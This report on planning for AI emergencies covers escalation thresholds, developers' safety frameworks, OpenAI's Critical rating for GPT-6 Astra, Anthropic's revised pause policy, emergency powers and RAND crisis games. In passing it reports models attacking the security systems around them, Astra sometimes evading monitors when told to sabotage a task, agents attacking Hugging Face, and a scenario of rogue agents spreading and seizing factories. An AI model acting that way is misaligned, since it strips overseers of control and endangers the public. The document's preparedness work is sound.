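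Suppose the alert arrives at 2:10 on a Saturday morning. The duty officer finds that a backup program read the weights, but nobody on shift knows who started it. At 2:30 the time allowed for an explanation runs out, and she cuts the connections. The cloud provider refuses to freeze a customer's account without a legal order, so she passes the case to the official who can sign one. At 9:00 an engineer wakes up, sees the messages and explains that he was testing a new storage supplier. The two signatories check the files and let the work resume.

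The company has lost about seven hours of training because of a mistake. It should still thank the duty officer, because otherwise the next one will wait for the engineer to wake up before acting.

### How much evidence to require

The right amount of evidence depends on what the measure costs. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, L is the extra loss from waiting when it is real, and F is the cost of acting on a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when

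p > F ÷ (F + L)

Suppose cutting the connections costs £1 million in lost work, and waiting until morning would add £199 million to the damage from a real escape. The officer should act if the chance of an escape is above 0.5%. If the measure were instead to shut down a data centre that hospitals and banks rely on, at a cost of £300 million, the chance would have to be above 60%. If both measures required the same standard of evidence, the officer would either cut the connections too late or shut down the data centre too readily.

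Even a threshold of 0.5% can be hard to reach, because real escapes are rare. If a monitor checks 10,000 tasks a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 3,650 false alarms a year. With one real escape a year, the chance that any given alarm is real is about 0.03%. A second check that removed 99% of the false alarms and kept the real one would raise this to almost 3%, which is enough to justify cutting the connections. (These figures are invented too.)

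OpenAI's monitoring has several stages for much the same reason. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored.

False alarms also disrupt customers' work. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. A hospital that used the model overnight would therefore need its own plan for interrupted tasks.

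### If-then commitments

The best-known responses that AI developers have agreed in advance are if-then commitments. The developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a given capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

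The capability in Karnofsky's example is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10%. The developer of a model with this capability could release it only in ways that reliably kept even a determined user from getting such advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

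Nobody can test this capability directly, since the ideal experiment would ask novices to build and release a real weapon. Researchers could give novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert act as a future model, see where the expert's advice helps most, and turn those exchanges into quick automated tests. The most common tests in 2024 were easier, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

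Developers can therefore leave a buffer by acting before a model reaches the threshold. The lead-time calculation from the previous section can help set the size of the buffer. If testing takes six weeks and stronger safeguards take another four months, the developer needs about five and a half months' notice. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 2.6-fold in that time, so a developer worried about 40-hour tasks should start this work when its models can complete tasks of about 15 hours.

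If-then commitments are attractive partly because people can agree on them while disagreeing about timelines. Safeguards are required only if tests find the capability, so people who expect it soon can expect safeguards soon, while people who doubt it will ever arrive can expect to do little beyond testing. But the Carnegie Endowment paper lists cases where the approach works poorly. It suits a few discrete catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents, and developers can't add safeguards to a model after publishing its weights. Karnofsky doubted that voluntary commitments would stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thought regulation would eventually have to back the commitments.

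Frontier safety frameworks apply this approach to a company's own models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The frameworks also became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, GovAI adds, so a badly worded threshold can end up in law.

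### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a single high-level instruction.

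The first test of what OpenAI would do at this level came in August 2026, with Astra. The company was already tightening its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The table compares OpenAI's steps with the April 2025 version of the framework, then in force.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What the framework called for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and add safeguards during development if it may reach Critical |
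| 18 August | Kept many Astra workloads on hold and promised to revise the framework | Revise the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a firm promise) |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for a future version of Astra under new security requirements | Have sufficient safeguards during development |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard |
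| 3 September | Released Astra, with its advanced cyber capabilities limited to a small group | Release only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

OpenAI did some of this well. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the August finding the day after the company reached it. "Cannot rule out" was also a good standard of evidence for tightening security, since waiting for proof would have left a potentially dangerous model less well protected.

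It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have halted all work on Astra. It paused only the activities that did not meet the new controls, and continued some training and testing. OpenAI took 25 days to decide whether Astra had reached the threshold. It could argue that the halt applied only to a model that had reached it, and that it did not yet know whether Astra had. This is a reasonable reading of the table in the OpenAI framework, but it gives a company a reason to stay unsure, because the company can keep developing a model until it decides.

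By then OpenAI had strong evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test Astra found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

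The evidence about the safeguards was weaker. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. The actual odds should be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI had other protections, including classifiers and extra restrictions on risky accounts.

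OpenAI also gave the models very difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

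It is hard to tell whether these safeguards met the Critical standard, because OpenAI had not defined that standard in its April 2025 framework. The framework gave examples of safeguards for High models and left the Critical ones for later. On 1 September OpenAI described two dangers that the safeguards had to cover, misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model, and listed what it had done about each. The announcement did not set a measurable standard for the safeguards, and *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that a rewrite was under way.

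OpenAI slowed down at considerable cost and seems to have followed much of its process, but it judged its safeguards against a standard it was still working out. It had almost 16 months to write that standard while no model was waiting for release. When a trigger has no written response, a planning unit should treat drafting one as its most urgent writing task, even if the trigger seems far away.

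OpenAI later made its procedure stricter. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated its next two models Critical for cyberattacks as well. Critical is the framework's highest level, so a further large jump in hacking ability would not cross any threshold. Once a model reaches the top level, the unit needs to add another above it.

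### Developers' thresholds differ

A government that hears a developer has "crossed a threshold" needs to know who set that threshold. This table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help to make known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons |
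| New weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without people | Significantly helps, for example, an expert-backed team to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical levels | No separate threshold |
| AI research | Critical if it makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or is a superhuman research scientist | Could fit two years of average 2018–2024 progress into one |
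| Sabotage by the AI | A subject for further research | A threshold of its own |

The cyber row matters most in practice. Astra's abilities put it at the top of OpenAI's scale, but an equally skilled Anthropic model would cross no cyber threshold because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has none. Anthropic might still catch the danger under its sabotage or AI research categories, or through its other security rules. But if a law required developers to report any model that crossed one of their own thresholds, OpenAI would have to report such a model and Anthropic might not.

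OpenAI sets its AI research threshold higher than Anthropic's. Its measure of progress requires roughly a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's requires a twofold one. The companies use different baseline years, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a model that tripled the pace of research would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

If developers shared one set of thresholds, their reports would be easier to compare and governments could more easily tie their own plans to those thresholds. But everyone could then overlook the same dangers. A sensible first step would be for developers to keep their own thresholds but report results from a few common tests, so that each government could judge models against the thresholds it has set.

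### When Anthropic would now pause

In its original policy, Anthropic made a fairly clear if-then commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It no longer makes that promise unconditionally.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, for AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic promises comprehensive logs of its critical development work, research into much stronger security, and published risk reports with outside review. It recommends that the industry go further and have a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has committed to follow the industry recommendations only when it is confident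 that other relevant developers are too.

Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would also no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So the policy could apparently require Anthropic to hold back only if its competitors are taking the same precautions or if it is far enough ahead to wait without losing its lead. Otherwise, Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it hasn't promised to.

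Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this has not happened yet. It also says it can't specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need, so its new policy calls for convincing arguments instead of fixed safety levels.

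An Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not. A critic replied in the comments that the old policy had been clear about when Anthropic would pause. The critic argued that if the promise had depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that down, and called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy a massive change.

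The critic has the stronger argument, because other people plan around a promise as it is written. A government that read the old policy could assume that one major developer would stop at a certain point. Anthropic's worry about competitors is still reasonable, but it could have addressed that worry in other ways. In a 2024 paper, Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop keeping its commitments if a developer without such commitments was close to building more capable models. OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

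These clauses have very different effects when a company doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which is most of the time. Under an escape clause, the company has to keep its promise until it learns that a competitor is close, whereas under Anthropic's condition the promise doesn't apply until the company is confident that its competitors are behaving well.

The new policy makes it easier for outsiders to follow Anthropic's reasoning. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months and grade itself against public goals. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of those reports and to approve the reviewers. These measures should help expose a bad decision, but a planning unit in government can no longer count on Anthropic to pause.

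### Thresholds that move as they come near

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies have already passed the points where they would once have promised to stop. Its example is a commitment someone might plausibly have written in 2020, to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done this or something close to it, so the post concludes that companies should pause now.

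One objection is that the condition was too vague. A model that deceives a tester in an artificial experiment is much less dangerous than one that deceives its developer for months, and an author in 2020 could not have known which would come first. People sometimes change a threshold because they have learned something. But the post is persuasive about the danger that people get used to each warning sign as it arrives and decide that the real one must be the next.

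A unit will have to revise its thresholds, but it can make self-serving revisions harder. It could record why it chose each threshold, bar changes once testing of an affected model has begun, and require a signature from someone who doesn't benefit from the launch. It should still be easy to tighten a threshold at any time. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to define its Critical standard before it saw Astra's results, or stop and explain why it hadn't.

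### Severity scales for governments

Governments need their own triggers because they can't rely on a developer to declare an emergency. Severity scales commonly provide such triggers for other hazards.

The United States has used a colour-coded scale for cyber incidents since 2016. It runs from white (baseline activity) through green, yellow, orange and red to black. Orange means that an incident is likely to have a demonstrable effect on, for example, public safety, national security or the economy. Incidents at this level or above count as significant and call for a coordinated response across agencies. Black means an imminent threat to people's lives, the stability of the government or wide-scale critical infrastructure services.

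A scale like this saves time, because an official who hears "red" knows roughly whom to alert. But because it measures expected harm, it could mislead responders dealing with a runaway copy. One copy on a rented server that has not attacked anyone might rate green or yellow, even though it is easiest to stop at that stage. There could be thousands of copies by the time the rating reached black.

An AI scale should therefore also measure how much control people still have. The Institute for Security and Technology's five levels of warning signs, described earlier, come closer to measuring this. A government could rate each incident on both scales and respond to the worse rating. A harmless AI copy that nobody could find would then be treated as urgently as a damaging one that engineers could switch off in a minute.

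#### When to tell other countries

International escalation needs a lower standard of evidence than a shutdown, since calling another government does little harm. The International Health Regulations offer a useful model from public health. A country assesses a disease event by asking whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of its assessment.

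With small changes, the same test would work for the runaway copy. The event is certainly unusual, and it could spread internationally as soon as the model can rent a foreign server. Two of the test's questions would therefore get a yes before anyone has shown serious harm. A government that waited for proof of harm might warn its neighbours only after the copy had reached them.

Each country makes its own assessment, which is a weakness because a government might hesitate to admit that a national champion had lost a model, especially if the weights were a military secret. Separating the notification from any admission of fault would help, as would limiting the first message to what other countries need for their own searches, such as the addresses the copy has used. Twenty-four hours is also slow for software, so countries with large data centres should probably agree to call each other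 within an hour or two.

### Emergency powers

Some measures, such as ordering a private company to disconnect a data centre, require legal powers that governments rarely use. Supporters of writing these powers in advance argue that officials would otherwise have to improvise them in a panic. Officials with a week to prepare can decide which machines an order covers, how to protect hospitals that depend on them and who pays for the damage. If they have only an hour, they will probably use the broadest power they can find.

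In the United States that power could be very broad. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of wire communications facilities after proclaiming a war or threat of war. Congress did not write it with cloud computing in mind, and lawyers could argue for days over whether a runaway model met that condition.

Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have long argued for tighter limits on presidential emergency powers. There is strong historical evidence for their case. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to limit emergencies by ending them after a year unless the president renewed them. But renewal is easy, and presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. The president can also veto a vote by Congress to end an emergency.

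A power to shut down AI systems would be especially tempting to misuse. A president could use it against a company that criticised the government, or to silence a service that millions use for news. A ready-made order would make this easier. Even an honest government might use it too readily, since officials tend to get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a business they closed unnecessarily.

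This is a good argument against broad powers but a weaker one against preparing narrow ones, because a government without an AI shutdown law still has its old emergency laws, which may have fewer protections. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is an example of how to limit a power in advance. Emergency regulations made under it lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

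An order for a runaway copy could be narrower still. It might cover only the servers that hold the copy and last for 72 hours. A judge could review it the next morning, and the government could compensate customers who lose service by mistake. If officials need more time, they should have to ask someone else for it. These limits also make the power easier to use, because the official on duty can sign an order that expires within days with less fear of making a terrible mistake.

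### Triggers without an owner

A plan can have a good threshold, solid evidence and a lawful measure, and still fail because nobody has the job of acting. For example, OpenAI's potential response to autonomous replication, the capability behind the runaway copy, is to move it from the second tier to the group of capabilities the company tracks most closely.

That instruction is sensible for the people who maintain the framework, but it gives a duty officer no action to take. OpenAI's monitoring rule would cover an escape that began during training, because it specifies when three teams should pause the work. It would not help much with a copy already running on someone else's computers.

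Gaps in responsibility are common where one organisation's plan ends and another's begins. For example, a government's plan may begin "on receiving a confirmed report" when nobody is responsible for confirming it. A planning unit can look for these gaps by writing a name, a deputy and a phone number beside every trigger, including those that depend on other organisations. It should then call each number, preferably outside working hours.

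## Rehearsing the plan

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a crisis talk through an invented one together. This can help a planning unit find out whether they know what to do and whether two sensible plans would conflict, which it can't learn by calling every number in a plan to check that the phones work. A drill goes further and has them carry out part of the response, such as waking the deputy or cutting a test cluster's connections.

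Exercises are especially good for finding what planners have missed, because another participant may think of it. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the researcher Yuna Wong recalls a remark by the economist Thomas Schelling that even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them.

### Building an exercise

Planners start with a question that could expose a weakness in the plan. ISIS Malaysia (2026), a policy institute in Kuala Lumpur, built a cyber exercise around whether people would know their responsibilities in a crisis or whether bureaucracy and uncertainty would get in the way. A developer worried about a runaway copy of a model could ask whether its weekend shift would reach the cloud provider within 45 minutes and get the account frozen.

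The players should be the people who would be on duty, not their managers. Someone also has to play the cloud provider, preferably an engineer from a real one, because the developer's own staff will probably overestimate how helpful the provider would be. A facilitator runs the clock and plays everyone else, and a notetaker watches without playing.

The opening situation should include only what the players would know at that moment. The facilitator then releases new information, which exercise designers call "injects". Each inject should test a particular part of the plan, as in this invented example.

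| Minute | What the players learn | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A log shows a very large file leaving the network | Whether anyone recognises the trigger |
| 10 | The duty officer isn't answering her phone | Whether the deputy knows he can decide alone |
| 30 | The cloud provider wants a legal order before it freezes the account | Whether anyone can reach the official who signs orders |
| 50 | A journalist asks whether a model has escaped | Who answers, and whether this distracts the responders |
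| 70 | A provider in another country reports the same customer | Whether the plan works abroad |

The notetaker records each decision, who made it, when, and what that person believed at the time. Notetakers can easily forget to write down beliefs, but this record matters because players who learn the answer at minute 70 tend to remember having suspected it at minute 10.

The unit then writes an after-action report that lists what went wrong and names one person to fix each fault by a set date. For example, if the provider wouldn't freeze the account, the company's chief lawyer might have 60 days to negotiate a new clause in the contract. The lawyer should agree to this role before the exercise, since people are less willing to accept a list of faults from an exercise they didn't attend. Once the fix is in place, the unit can replay the relevant ten minutes to see whether it works.

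### Robot Insurgency, step by step

RAND has applied this kind of exercise to AGI in a series called "Day After AGI", but the format is much older. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how researchers used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation and later took security officials and telecommunications companies through an imaginary cyber crisis. When RAND published its first report on the AGI series in October 2025, Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run took two hours, which implies an average of about 13 players.

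The Robot Insurgency scenario resembles the case of the runaway copy, but at a much later stage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The team wanted to learn which issues players would struggle to understand, and which response capacities and playbooks (written response plans) they would wish they had.

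Players needed no preparation. They took the roles of senior members of the National Security Council, and the facilitator played the national security adviser who had called them together. Each player represented the interests of an assigned office but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. The game was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

In the first turn, an expert briefed the players about a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players asked questions, discussed options prepared by their fictional staff, and decided what to recommend to the president.

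The second turn took place a week later. The players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals. The players chose new measures and then looked back at their first decisions. In some runs they also discussed what the government could have done before the crisis.

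The notetakers recorded what players asked for, as well as needs they only implied. RAND analysts then compared the notes from the four runs.

#### What the players struggled with

All four groups spent much of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, players saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. Doing both would be very hard, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first week could make the right response almost impossible in the second. Attribution also took time in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits a week after the attack ended.

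Players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But when they tried to shut down vulnerable machines, they didn't know which ones the country had, which were most at risk, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Foreign companies had made many of the robots. Players who wanted a list of infrastructure to protect resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

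They also wanted to attack the rogue AI, but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others worried that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

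All four groups recommended responses that relied on coordination with companies and foreign governments, but players in only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the networks they would use to coordinate. A planning unit could act on this within a week by checking whether its contacts have another way to reach one another.

### What the other games add

Other RAND games put players in similar roles but changed the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They were less sure whether to restrict AI models or concentrate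 on the people most likely to misuse them.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* draws on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish genuine protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They also noted that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

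In the Two Moonshots scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players in the six runs first had to decide whether to believe these claims. Their advice depended largely on what they already feared. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

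RAND has also published a synthesis of 26 loss-of-control games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. This range is useful because a loss of control that begins in a European power grid would involve different officials from one that begins in an American data centre.

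A second set of 26 games covers economic disruption. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. Both sets include the Business and Civil Society scenario, so some games may appear in both and the total may be less than 52.

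#### Findings that recur

In several of these games, players had to act before they knew what was happening. They needed to identify an attacker in Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare, and to check a company's claim in Two Moonshots. In Viral Uplift, they wanted earlier warning of an outbreak. People who can analyse a strange event in its first few hours would be useful in all four crises, so a planning unit could start with them.

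Players also repeatedly found that they depended on private companies. In Robot Insurgency, they noted that most AI expertise was in the private sector and that the government would need information from the owners of affected networks. In the economic games, they worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND recommends that the government build its own capacity to evaluate frontier AI instead of relying on developers' reports about themselves.

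The demand for playbooks also recurs, but this is weaker evidence because RAND asked players which playbooks they wanted, so they were likely to name some. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), a game about attacks on American infrastructure during a foreign war, offers some support, since its players also needed playbooks and clearer authority for federal action. The repeated requests could mean that American crisis planning has a real weakness, that crisis games tend to make people ask for more planning, or both.

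### What AI developers rehearse

AI developers hold exercises too. OpenAI's 2023 framework recommended safety drills at least once a year, partly to practise responding well under commercial pressure. This practice is useful because stopping a valuable training run a week before a launch is much harder than planning to stop one.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately preparing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut people off from banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. The planners assumed that Democrats would be stronger after the midterm elections and would try to shut AI down quickly.

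An OpenAI spokesperson said that teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises, and that the company does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. The spokesperson did not confirm that the exercises cover a political revolt, or say who takes part and what the company has changed as a result. Anthropic declined to comment.

Some outsiders doubt the premise. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called the idea of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched". Planners don't have to settle this, because a power cut caused by one criminal with an AI tool would test many of the same arrangements.

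#### Limiting harm and protecting the company

Curi reported that the planning included looking for worst cases but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. According to *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, this means that the companies fear public anger more than the harm itself. The evidence doesn't establish that, because a company can have one group preparing for an escape and another preparing for the hearings afterwards. But outsiders should not count the second group's work as preparation for the escape.

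In the runaway copy case, an exercise meant to limit harm would test how quickly staff can cut connections, warn the cloud provider, and give investigators the logs. One meant to protect the company would test what the chief executive tells a Senate committee, who calls the largest investors, and how the company argues against a ban.

These aims can coincide. Suppose a developer tells banks within an hour that one of its models may be attacking them. The banks can disconnect the affected systems, and the developer can later show that it didn't hide the problem. This works only if the reporting rules already exist.

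Briefing Congress could also reduce harm. Members who have already thought about which data centres a shutdown order should cover are less likely to vote for a badly drafted one in a panic. Companies know a lot that legislators need to learn. However, Curi also reported that executives wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. Members of Congress would therefore be wise to also hear from cloud providers, emergency managers and the companies' critics.

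The aims conflict when a useful step is expensive or embarrassing. Lawyers may want to delay a warning until they know who is liable, or managers may hesitate to switch off a model that brings in millions of dollars a day. A developer that is serious about limiting harm should include at least one such choice in every exercise and see what its staff do.

### What the games can't show

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the findings from early plays of Breakwater, a game about attacks on a rival's AI programme, as initial observations and hypotheses. It makes sense to treat findings from the Day After games the same way. The games are good evidence of what the players thought and overlooked, but they can't show that the measures the players wanted would work.

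For Robot Insurgency, RAND looked partly for players with an interest in AI policy, who may take a rogue AI more seriously than a typical cabinet would. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across its four runs, and analysts filled the other 33. Everyone in the fourth run came from government, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. RAND listed no one from an AI developer or cloud provider, even though players kept wanting to coordinate with such companies.

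Two hours is also short for a crisis that lasts more than a week. Short sessions let RAND run the game often and attract busy people, but players don't have to cope with fatigue or leaks to the press. The scenario begins with 26 people dead, so everyone knows there is an emergency. A runaway copy is easiest to stop when the only sign of it is a strange line in a log, and this game doesn't test whether anyone would notice that line.

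A game's design can also influence its outcome. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a small wargame in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The models avoided war in the first two versions. In the third, the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear attacks. The essay notes that a few runs can't prove that the new goal was the cause, but the result is still a useful warning for RAND's games, where players discuss options that the designers wrote.

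Summaries can also lose the most useful remarks. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine 26 sets of notes from its economic games, and then reviewed the result. That is reasonable for so many notes, but a search for common themes could easily miss a point raised in only one session, such as the one about the telephones.

#### Testing an idea from a game

War on the Rocks also criticises human wargames. Most of the "analytic" games its contributors had reviewed, meaning games designed like experiments, had too few control runs and inadequate statistics. Control runs require many extra games. Suppose RAND tested whether a tool that quickly identifies attackers helps players isolate the right data centres, and players succeeded in four of ten games without the tool and seven of ten with it (invented figures). If the tool made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large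 in its favour nearly one time in five.

RAND would need about 40 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 40% to 70%, by the usual statistical standard. That makes 80 games in total, more than the 52 runs Girven counted. RAND plans a step in this direction. Future players of Robot Insurgency may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may have better-protected infrastructure.

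A cheaper approach is to test one claim from the game separately. The Center for Advanced Red Teaming (2021) did this for a study of information campaigns. It began with 46 propositions, drawn partly from tabletop exercises, reduced them to 12 ideas, and tested these in six experiments with 223 participants. The participants were US residents standing in for people in Taiwan and southeast Europe, so the results may not fully apply to those populations. But a similar experiment could give officials different evidence about who launched an attack and test whether their advice changes as much as it did in Robot Insurgency.

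#### Do exercises improve later performance?

None of this shows whether people who have taken part in an exercise handle a real crisis better. RAND records what players discuss in its games, but not how they perform at work months later. Asking players whether they feel better prepared wouldn't show this either, because an enjoyable exercise can increase their confidence without helping them respond faster.

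Real AI crises are too rare to show quickly whether exercises help, but a unit can measure part of their effect with drills. It could randomly choose half of its duty officers to do a tabletop exercise this month and have the rest do it next month. Between the two sessions, it would send every officer the same unannounced alert and time how long each took to reach the cloud provider. If the officers who had done the exercise took 20 minutes on average and the others took 50, the exercise was probably worth the afternoon it took. A unit with only eight officers would need to repeat the drill before trusting a smaller difference.

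The test would cover only the part of the plan that people had rehearsed. Officers who have practised the same escape scenario many times might even do worse in an unfamiliar crisis if they repeat the usual response. The unit should therefore vary the details of the drill and sometimes use a scenario in which that response would be wrong.

### Exercises that change nothing

When everything goes well in an exercise, it is usually because the facilitator helped players past the difficult moments or the organisers chose a scenario that the plan already covers. Less often, it is because the plan is excellent. A unit should expect to find several faults in any plan it rehearses for the first time.

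It is also a bad sign if the real decision-makers send deputies who would have no authority in a crisis, or if everybody knows the date and rereads the plan the night before. Some exercises stop, perhaps for lack of time, just as the players reach the first painful choice, such as whether to shut down a data centre. The players then never make the decision that the exercise was held to rehearse.

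Finding faults in a plan isn't enough if nobody has to fix them. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared. Many of the recommended improvements were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived a little over three years later.

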